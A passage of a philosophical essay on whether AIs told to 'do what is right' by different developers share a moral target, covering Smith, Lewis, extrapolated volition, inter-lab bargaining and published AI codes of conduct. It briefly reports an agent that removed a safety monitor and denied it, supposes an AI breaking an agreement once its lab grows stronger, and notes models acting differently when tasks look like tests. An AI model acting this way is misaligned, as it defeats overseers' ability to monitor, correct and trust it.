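Yudkowsky's hopes for agreement rested largely on the shared evolution of human minds, which gives no reason to expect an AI to agree. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, offers an account that could cover both humans and AIs. On this account, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One uncontroversial principle is that people who think something is desirable, and see how they could bring it about, are irrational if they see nothing desirable in doing so. Smith suggests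 that a principle of limited altruism may be valid in the same way: if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. If so, anyone, human or not, who accepted the facts about the pain but had no desire to help would be reasoning badly. Kant likewise thought that the moral law applied to every rational being.

Smith does not claim to have proved that there are such principles. If there aren't any, he says, every judgment that an act is right is strictly false, unless we revise our idea of rightness, perhaps in a relativist direction. Limited altruism also wouldn't settle the dispute between Ana and Ben, who both want to relieve suffering but disagree about whether an AI may lie to do it. Settling that would require a further principle of reason about lying.

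Smith quotes Simon Blackburn, who calls the hope of proving that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Blackburn thinks moral considerations move people only because of desires we have to take for granted. Smith answers that our habit of answering "12" when asked for the sum of 7 and 5 also depends on a disposition we take for granted, and that nobody thinks this makes arithmetic arbitrary.

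The comparison with arithmetic is less convincing for AIs. A machine that couldn't add would be bad at almost everything, but one that ignored pain might make paperclips very well. Arbital argues that inspecting such a machine would not reveal any valid argument it had dropped by mistake. It considers calling the machine unreasonable a word game, and a dangerous one if it leads developers to expect good behaviour by default.

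Ana and Ben are both human, so they need less than this to converge, but the evidence is still discouraging. Marques (2019), in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, points to variation in taste, humour and the moral codes of different cultures. She cites, among other work, surveys by Sarkissian and colleagues and by Khoo and Knobe, but these are weak support because they did not measure how far moral codes differ. Differences between present codes also show little about what people would think after ideal reflection.

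Professional philosophers are a better test, since many of them have spent years on the relevant arguments. Nolan cites a 2009 survey in which under 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that includes Ana's utilitarianism. If ordinary reflection reliably led people to one answer about whether consequences are all that matter, we would expect philosophers to be nearly unanimous by now. The survey is only modest evidence, because philosophers also have short lives and reputations to protect, and nobody knows what they would think after ten thousand years.

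People may also fail to converge because principles that agree in familiar cases can conflict in unfamiliar ones. "Produce as much happiness as possible" and "make existing people happy" both imply that we should cure a sick child. But they can conflict if an AI could bring billions of happy new people into existence by making those already alive somewhat worse off. Someone who has only dealt with cases like the sick child may not have been following one principle rather than the other, so they could come to accept either on reflection. Advanced AIs would make such choices more common, so their developers' standards might differ most where the AIs had the most power.

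Even one person might not converge on a single answer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines spending years educating Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, until he could write one. Yudkowsky expects that different possible future Freds would write different AIs. If Ana's conclusions similarly depended on which arguments she met first, "Ana's idealised standards" would not refer to any one set of standards. Her AI would need a further rule for choosing one set before anyone could compare her standards with Ben's.

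Believers in convergence can reply that reflective people would probably agree about the most serious questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and that many of their remaining differences would be about how they themselves want to live. An AI with plentiful resources could let them live differently. That is a good reason to expect partial convergence, but it doesn't resolve the case of the false address, because the AI must either lie to the man or not.

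Kant added that even if everyone agreed about what brings happiness, their agreement would be contingent and could not be the basis of a moral law. The labs could make do with a contingent agreement, but they would have to find out whether it existed.

### Lewis's "we"

Suppose instead that "right" has a group reading and refers to standards that Ana and Ben share with other people. Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), reprinted from the symposium that included Smith's paper, proposes a theory of this kind for value. On this theory, the values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Marques explains that valuing something is desiring to desire it, so a smoker who wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which we vividly imagine what the thing would be like.

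Lewis then has to say who "we" are. In a passage that Marques quotes, he means all mankind if possible. If not, he means everyone alive nowadays, or everyone except some peculiar people on distant islands, or just the two people talking, or in the last resort only himself. Lewis describes this as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise". An AI could apply the idea as follows:

1. Check whether all humans would value a thing under ideal conditions. If they would, it is a value for Ana and Ben alike.
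2. If they would not, try a slightly smaller group that includes the speaker.
3. Continue until the members of the group agree, or until only the speaker is left.

The AIs would then share a target on any question where step 1 succeeds, as it might for the relief of pain. But Ana and Ben most need a shared target on questions where people disagree, and the group shrinks on those questions. When it shrinks to the people in the conversation, it leaves Ben out, because Ana is typing an instruction to a machine and not talking to him.

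Marques reports a dilemma that Andy Egan raised for this theory. If "we" means everybody, there may be nothing that we would all be disposed to value, and so no values. If "we" can mean a smaller group, each group will have its own values, and people with different dispositions won't be talking about the same thing. The labs' AIs may therefore have no target on the first reading and different targets on the second. Marques accepts the second reading and explains the speakers' conflict by the attitudes they convey, but this doesn't make the AIs' targets any more alike.

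A lab could require agreement among nearly everybody instead of everybody. It would then have to choose a threshold, and both labs would have to choose the same one. They would also have to decide whether "we" includes AIs. If "we" included AIs and the rule required unanimity, a single paperclip maximiser could veto every human value.

Even a complete list of shared values might not settle what is right. Nolan observes that theories like Lewis's explain why people pursue what they value, but not yet why they obey moral constraints unrelated to pursuing values. For example, Ana and Ben might both value honesty and still disagree about whether to tell one lie to prevent a hundred others. The false address raises the same kind of question, because Ben's objection isn't that it would reduce the amount of honesty in the world.

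### Naming the same procedure

The labs could stop relying on what "right" means and give both AIs the same procedure to follow. The best-known candidate is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would extrapolate the volition of every human being and act where those volitions agree. The AI would be more cautious about acting on an extrapolation that has "spread", "muddle" or "distance". Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance means the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

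A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

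If both labs used this procedure, Ana's and Ben's standards wouldn't have to converge. Ana and Ben would be just two of the billions of people whose wishes the AIs consulted. The two AIs might make different predictions about what people would want, but each could learn from the other's evidence and leave the job to the other if the other was equally competent.

The labs would need to specify exactly the same procedure, and they could use the same name for different ones. Some common descriptions contain indexicals of their own. Yudkowsky writes of "our wish if we knew more", which brings back the question of who "we" are. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* refers to currently existing humans, so two labs that started their AIs ten years apart would consult different populations. The labs could solve these problems by listing who counts and fixing a date.

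It is harder to specify how to improve people. Critics object that different ways of idealising people will give different answers, and that nobody can choose between them without relying on values. If someone gives up a scruple about lying after hearing a clever argument, Ana may say that they are now better informed, while Ben may say that the argument has corrupted them. Yudkowsky partly anticipates the problem. The procedure counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and it can rewrite or even replace itself. But the labs still have to start with some version, and different starting versions could rewrite themselves differently.

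This objection is more serious for the claim that the procedure is neutral than for the claim that AIs can share it. Ana and Ben could toss a coin to pick a starting version, and both AIs would then have the same target. But it would be hard to insist that whatever the procedure recommended was morally right, and Ana or Ben might regret the choice.

The procedure may also fail to produce an answer. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky says, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". A young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. If both AIs call programmers, Ana's will presumably call someone at Ana's lab and Ben's someone at Ben's, and the developers' different standards will matter again. To prevent this, the labs would have to name one person or committee for both AIs to consult.

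Yudkowsky designed the procedure for a superintelligence, not a chatbot, but we can still apply it to the case of the violent man. People's extrapolated wishes would presumably be strongly against helping him find his former partner, so neither AI would give him the real address. Those wishes might differ on whether to give him a false one, in which case a cautious AI would probably not lie, as Ben wanted. A procedure that requires more agreement for acting than for holding back will tend to favour people whose standards are mainly prohibitions.

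### Bargaining over computing time

The labs might decide not to wait for any of this and just look for a compromise. Suppose a government offers them joint use of a large computer for one project. Ana wants to run an AI companion that tells lonely people kind lies whenever that cheers them up. Ben wants a reference service that answers questions truthfully but comforts hardly anyone. A colleague suggests a companion that never lies. Each developer scores the options by their own standards:

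| Project | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Companion that tells kind lies | 10 | 0 |
| Truthful reference service | 0 | 10 |
| Companion that never lies | 7 | 7 |

They could also fight for control of the computer, through lawyers and lobbyists, and the winner would choose the project. A fight costs each of them *c* points, whoever wins. If Ana wins with probability *p*, then:

Ana expects 10*p* − *c*

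Ben expects 10(1 − *p*) − *c*

At even odds, each expects 5 − *c*, where *c* is the number of points each side loses by fighting. Both therefore prefer the compromise, which gives each of them 7, even if *c* is 0. If Ana wins with probability 0.8, she expects 8 − *c*, so she prefers the compromise only if *c* is more than 1. Ben expects only 2 − *c*, so he prefers the compromise whatever *c* is. Both prefer it when Ana's probability of winning, *p*, is between (3 − *c*)/10 and (7 + *c*)/10. That range is 0.3 to 0.7 when *c* is 0 and 0.2 to 0.8 when *c* is 1.

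If Ana is too strong to accept the compromise, she and Ben can look for another deal. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, so that Ana expects 7.5 from a fight and Ben expects 1.5. They could instead draw lots, with a one in three chance of running Ana's project and a two in three chance of running the companion that never lies. Ana would then expect 8 and Ben about 4.7, so both would do better than by fighting. The main objection to treating such a compromise as a moral target is that Ben would get less than at even odds only because Ana's lab is more powerful, although nothing about honesty or loneliness has changed. The lonely people who will use the companion also have no say in the bargain, except to the extent that Ana and Ben care about them.

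The labs may also fail to reach a deal because they misjudge the odds. If Ana and Ben each think they have a 0.8 chance of winning, each expects 8 − *c*. When *c* is less than 1, both will turn down the compromise, although they can't both be right about their chances.

The example also assumes that Ben's standards can give every option a score. Standard decision theory ranks options by their expected value, and Nolan notes that philosophers disagree about how seriously this threatens moral theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. Ben can accept the companion that never lies. But drawing lots would mean agreeing to a one in three chance of running a machine that lies to lonely people, and he might think it wrong to agree to that, whatever he stood to gain on average.

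### Keeping a deal and sharing a target

Suppose the labs settle on the companion that never lies, and both AIs work on it. Each AI may still have its original target and be following the plan only because it is the best deal available. If so, the deal may not last. Ana's AI might learn that her lab has grown stronger and would now win a fight with probability 0.95. By Ana's standards, breaking the agreement would then be worth 8.5, after subtracting 1 for losses from fighting, while keeping it would be worth only 7. Her AI would have a reason to break it unless her standards forbid breaking promises or Ben's lab can impose a large enough penalty.

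The labs could instead give both AIs the same target by deleting "do what is right" from their instructions and telling each to maximise the sum of the two developers' scores. The companion that never lies has a total of 14. A fight has an expected total of 10 − 2*c*, whatever the odds, so neither AI would have a reason to start one just because one lab had become stronger.

The two arrangements would lead to different choices if someone thought of a new project that scored 10 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Its total is 15, so two AIs maximising the sum would both switch to it. If they were only keeping a deal, Ana's AI would propose switching and Ben's would refuse, because Ben's score would fall from 7 to 5. Sharing a target can therefore require Ben's AI to accept a worse result by Ben's standards than the original deal gave. That is a good reason for a lab to prefer a deal, even though a deal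 is less stable.

The labs would also have to agree on how to add up the scores. Suppose Ben had scored the projects out of 20 instead of 10, without changing his mind about any of them. The companion that never lies would then have a total of 21 and the new project 20, so the AIs would not switch. Ana and Ben must decide how many of his points equal one of hers. Neither of their moral systems provides a neutral way to do that, so they would probably have to bargain.

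Once they fix the weights, both AIs will treat the violent man the same way. If lying to him has the higher total, Ben's AI will give him the false address. Ben will still say it did something wrong, even though it followed its instruction exactly.

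## What AI companies' published instructions mean by moral words

Real AI companies give their models much longer instructions than Ana's. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Six weeks earlier, Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The comparison below covers these two documents. We can ask whose standards their moral words depend on without assuming that either company has a theory of meaning, since a company can write "minimise harm" without any view about what makes something a harm.

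### OpenAI's five values

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions give out. It therefore organised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises. The last column of this table is an interpretation and not part of the Spec:

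| Value | How OpenAI explains it | Whose standards settle how it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Be faithful to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | The user's, within limits that OpenAI and the developer set |
| Minimise harm | Respect firm safety boundaries and consider foreseeable consequences | OpenAI's for the firm boundaries, otherwise unclear |
| Be honest and transparent | Tell the truth about what the model knows, does and is unsure about | Mostly a question of fact |
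| Facilitate human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Those of the person choosing |
| Act with care | Attend to the people affected, follow relevant social and professional norms, and do reliable work | Partly those of a community or profession |

None of the five is an instruction to do what is right. Ana and Ben could agree about whether a model had told the truth about what it knew, even if their moral standards differed greatly. But the values can conflict. If a model refuses to answer the violent man, he finds his former partner, but giving him a false address would be lying. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The false address is a difficult case, and a list of values doesn't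 settle it unless something also determines how much each value counts.

OpenAI settles some conflicts with a chain of command. It writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. So Ana and Ben could end up with different instructions without working for rival labs, if they both built products on GPT, OpenAI's name for the model, and changed different defaults.

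Two copies of GPT with identical settings can have different goals. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask GPT to negotiate the rent. Both copies are instructed to be faithful to the user's intent, but one tries to raise the rent and the other tries to lower it, so neither could achieve its goal by leaving the negotiation to the other. "The user" works much as indexical relativists think "right" does, with a constant rule and a content that changes from one conversation to the next. But unlike with "right", everyone can see that the content of "the user" changes, so nobody thinks the two copies are contradicting each other about what the rent should be.

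The reference to "relevant social and professional norms" is closer to a group reading. It raises the same problem as the case of the young woman in France, who belonged to two communities with different standards. Suppose a hospital's professional norms require staff to tell dying patients the truth, while a patient's family comes from a community that considers this cruel. Someone has to decide which norms are relevant, and they can't do that by consulting the norms themselves. The Spec's separate value of honesty would probably stop GPT from lying to the patient, but it might not settle whether GPT should raise the subject.

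### Acting on what people would want

OpenAI also limits how its models may use idealised standards. In the Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person truly wants or which choices a future society ought to make. GPT should consider how users might respond if they had better information or more time to think. If someone wants to send an angry email, for example, GPT can point out that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

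This gives extrapolated volition an advisory role. Suppose GPT predicted that Ana would give up utilitarianism after enough reflection. It could show her the arguments that would change her mind, but it should not start following standards she doesn't hold yet. The mention of future society seems to also rule out acting on a private forecast of what humanity would want after reflection. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, including those in the Spec.

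The drawback is that people's current mistakes still influence what the AI does. If Ana has misread a table and still insists on her policy after GPT has pointed out the mistake, GPT will normally follow her, provided the policy is within GPT's limits. The advantage is that GPT has less reason to talk her into new standards that would be easier to satisfy, and she finds out where its prediction of her views differs from what she thinks they are.

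OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats this as a goal for the company, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. The October 2026 revision of the spec removed a section headed "love humanity", which OpenAI classed as guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. The removal matters for the question of targets because a model that loved humanity would have a reason to help people who weren't its users, whereas one that serves its users' intentions needs a separate instruction to do so.

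None of this establishes GPT's moral target, which depends on what the model actually pursues. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin adds that a week before the new version appeared, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft code of conduct covers the models that the company builds itself. It runs to 37 pages and aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task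 (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", September 2026). Microsoft's models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

In practice, "human control" means control by particular people with their own standards, although "humanist" might suggest the standards of humanity as a whole. Suppose Ana's lab and Ben's lab both adopt Microsoft's ranking. Each AI will presumably let its own lab's staff shut it down and ignore a stranger from the other lab. Because the same words refer to different overseers in each lab, the AIs could still work against each other whenever their overseers did.

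OpenAI includes a similar requirement, which is the clearest point of agreement between the two documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, notes that GPT must remain correctable and must not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. This requirement also lets people act without agreeing on what "right" means, because an overseer can stop an AI that is about to do something terrible without first defining what makes it terrible. But the overseer then applies their own standards, so Ana might stop an AI that Ben would have left running.

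Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft is looking for feedback on its principles, and OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. If both companies listened to the same public and gave its answers the same weight, their documents might become more alike. The companies would still have to decide how to handle conflicting objections.

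### What models' answers can show

A published document doesn't show what a model pursues, so researchers have tried asking the models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then gave the outcomes scores that best accounted for each model's choices. They found that models' preferences tended to grow more alike as the models became more capable.

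*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on requests written to force a choice between two legitimate values, and found many on which models from different companies behaved very differently. The paper treats such differences as a sign that a company's specification was contradictory or too open to interpretation. The two results are compatible, since models could agree about most outcomes and still disagree when two good things conflict. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best ones.

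Suppose a study did find that Ana's and Ben's AIs agreed on 99.8% of questions. They might differ only on the one question in 500 that involved a lie that would make people happier. The result would look like strong evidence of a shared target, although one AI would deceive people and the other wouldn't. If the test contained no questions about such lies, the AIs would agree every time.

Two AIs can also give identical answers but have different goals if the answers contain indexicals. Asked who should get the last appointment at a clinic, both might answer "my user", but each would try to get the appointment for a different person. And an AI might answer a questionnaire one way and act another way when its choice has consequences. OpenAI tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test, presumably because a model that thought nothing was at stake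 might behave differently.

Different answers don't prove that the targets differ either, because two AIs with the same target may answer differently after reading different trials of a new drug. A better test would be to give both AIs the same evidence, let each examine the other's reasoning, and see whether their answers still differed. Even then, the difference might arise because one AI is worse at reasoning.

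Different models can also give different answers when they apply the same document. In 2025 OpenAI compared people's views about how its models should respond with rankings from a model prompted to apply the Spec. The two broadly matched, but OpenAI warned that the Spec was inherently underspecified, so the rankings would depend partly on which model produced them. It gave the example of the sentence "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which can be interpreted in many ways. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which had probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Two labs that adopted the same document word for word could therefore still have different targets.

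### Letting the AI work out what "right" means

A developer could tell a capable AI to do what is right and rely on its understanding of English, instead of writing a long document. Bostrom's proposal works this way. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* states the assumption behind it, which concerns a powerful AI that understands language well and no longer makes mistakes that a human wouldn't make. If we ask this AI to "do the right thing", or to "do the right thing, defined the right way", the claim is that its understanding of "right" will lead it to what we would intuitively recognise as right.

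The page also gives several reasons to doubt this, one of which concerns learning from examples. Suppose eighteen things matter to whether an act is right, but only seventeen of them vary in the examples an AI learns from. The AI can't learn from those examples that the eighteenth matters. If nobody showed it a lie that made someone happier, for instance, it couldn't tell Ana's "right" from Ben's. The problem gets worse if the AI searches for the act that best fits what it has learned, because it will tend to find extreme cases unlike any of the examples.

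Another reason is that "right" needs more philosophy than most words. People reason in new ways when they try to work out what is right, which they don't need to do to sort blue things from green ones. If an AI tried to avoid the philosophy by defining "right" as whatever a simulated human would agree to call right, and then looked for the acts that people would most readily agree to, it might find arguments that were overwhelmingly persuasive but wrong.

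A reply on the same page calls these arguments weak. Even if human values are complicated, an AI may just need proportionally more data to learn them. "Right" doesn't mean "what a human would call right after a persuasive argument", so an AI that understood the word wouldn't use that definition. And the AI needn't rate how right every outcome is and then look for the highest rating. Like most people, it could have an incomplete set of tentative views, some quite firm, such as a strong objection to violating people's autonomy.

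Language models now support the reply in one respect. They have learned to discuss right and wrong fluently from large amounts of text, and they can usually tell what someone who uses these words has in mind. But if indexical relativism is true, Ana's and Ben's instructions remain different even if a model understands English perfectly.

Adding "defined the right way" doesn't help, because the second "right" depends on the speaker too. Ana would be asking for the definition that her own standards favour, and Ben for the one that his favour. They might want the same definition, since Ana could have utilitarian reasons for wanting AIs to use Ben's. But whether they did would depend on facts about trust and happiness, not on how well the AIs understood English.

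### The argument from intent

Some people who work on AI alignment think that developers needn't settle such questions in advance. They imagine an intent-aligned AI, meaning one that carries out commands as the person giving them intended. Suppose the head of a lab tells it to maximise ethical goodness. Critics worry that it might settle on a bad theory of ethics, because nobody has yet worked out a good one. The argument against them runs as follows:

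1. Immediately after giving the command, the head of the lab could answer questions about it. Might ethical goodness include things you haven't thought of? Yes. Does it give special weight to your friends? No. If power corrupted you, would the meaning of your command change? No.
2. The answers show that the command already allowed for ignorance, favouritism and corruption.
3. If the AI were about to do something clearly bad, the head of the lab would therefore not have intended it.
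4. An intent-aligned AI would then not do it.

On this argument, the remaining worry is that the person giving the command might have different ethics from one's own. That person could be selfish or malicious, or a weaker AI could already have persuaded everyone to want something absurd. But if the argument is right, the choice of who gives the command should make only a modest difference to how well things turn out among people who are fairly unselfish and want everyone to have a say.

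This is a good reply to the fear that an AI will interpret moral words like a careless lawyer. It also fits Ana's case, since she could explain that she wants her AI to help people and not just to win her approval. But the original problem about Ana and Ben remains. Each has an AI that does exactly what its developer intended, yet the violent man gets different answers from them, which matters a lot for him and even more for his former partner.

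Suppose the AI asks Ana, "Do you mean right by your own standards, or just right?" She would probably say "just right", and add that Ben's AI ought to reach the same answer if it reasons well. If indexical relativism is true, no property fits that description. Her AI could use her standards anyway, look for standards she shares with Ben, or tell her that her command rests on a mistake. It can't choose by consulting her intention, because she intended something that doesn't exist. To know that it faces this choice, the AI needs at least a provisional view about metaethics.

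Telling her seems best, and it is roughly what OpenAI wants GPT to do when a request is ambiguous or the user might not endorse it on reflection. But if Ana then chose her own standards and Ben chose his, their AIs would still differ, although the conversation would have made the difference explicit.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI alignment, thinks metaethics is among alignment's central problems. Dai argues that researchers tend to imagine an AI serving someone like themselves, who knows their values may be mistaken and wants to think carefully about them. An AI could help such a person without knowing their true values, by keeping them safe and giving them time and resources to reflect.

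Many people aren't like that. In Dai's view, moral beliefs often develop through competition for status, which can push one value to an extreme while everyone involved sees the change as moral progress. Dai's example is filial piety in China, where admiration for devoted children grew until people held up as a model someone who had cut off their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. When someone's convictions can shift this far under social pressure, and they have no interest in examining them, it is hard to say what their real values are. An AI needs some answer to serve that person's intentions over a long period. If it just gave them enormous power, Dai thinks the result could be as bad as a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, because both would reshape the world around more or less random values.

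This objection doesn't depend on relativism, but relativism makes it harder to answer. A moral realist can say that the devoted child was mistaken about what children owe their parents. An indexical relativist who uses present standards must allow that the child may have spoken truly in calling the sacrifice right. One who uses idealised standards can say that the child was probably mistaken, but must explain which kinds of reflection improve a person's standards and which merely change them.

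Dai also thinks that alignment researchers are too confident in their own metaethical theories. For example, someone who is sure that there are no moral facts may conclude that people can't be wrong about their values and that it is therefore safe to give them whatever they want. Dai compares this with cryptography, where engineers warn each other not to rely on their own encryption schemes until experts have examined them thoroughly. In Dai's view, people may explore any theory of "right" but shouldn't build a powerful AI that depends on it.

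One critic replied that people who reject moral facts can share the concern about giving people power, because there can be many bad ways to reflect on one's values even if no single way is correct. One bad way is to reflect under the influence of a manipulative AI. Dai accepted that such people can see the danger, but still worried that a plan built on the wrong theory would make it worse.

Dai would prefer plans that don't depend on disputed philosophy. Failing that, developers should explain why their plan would turn out well, or at least acceptably, on every metaethical view that people now find plausible. The instruction "Do what is right" does badly on this test, because the correct theory of "right" determines even whether Ana's and Ben's AIs have the same target.

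Instructions to follow people's intentions and accept correction do better, because they can work no matter what "right" means. But they rely on the people in charge to notice their own mistakes. GPT is supposed to warn a user who is about to send an angry email, then let them send it. The same policy is much riskier when the user is as unreflective as Dai fears and the request would give them lasting control over other people.
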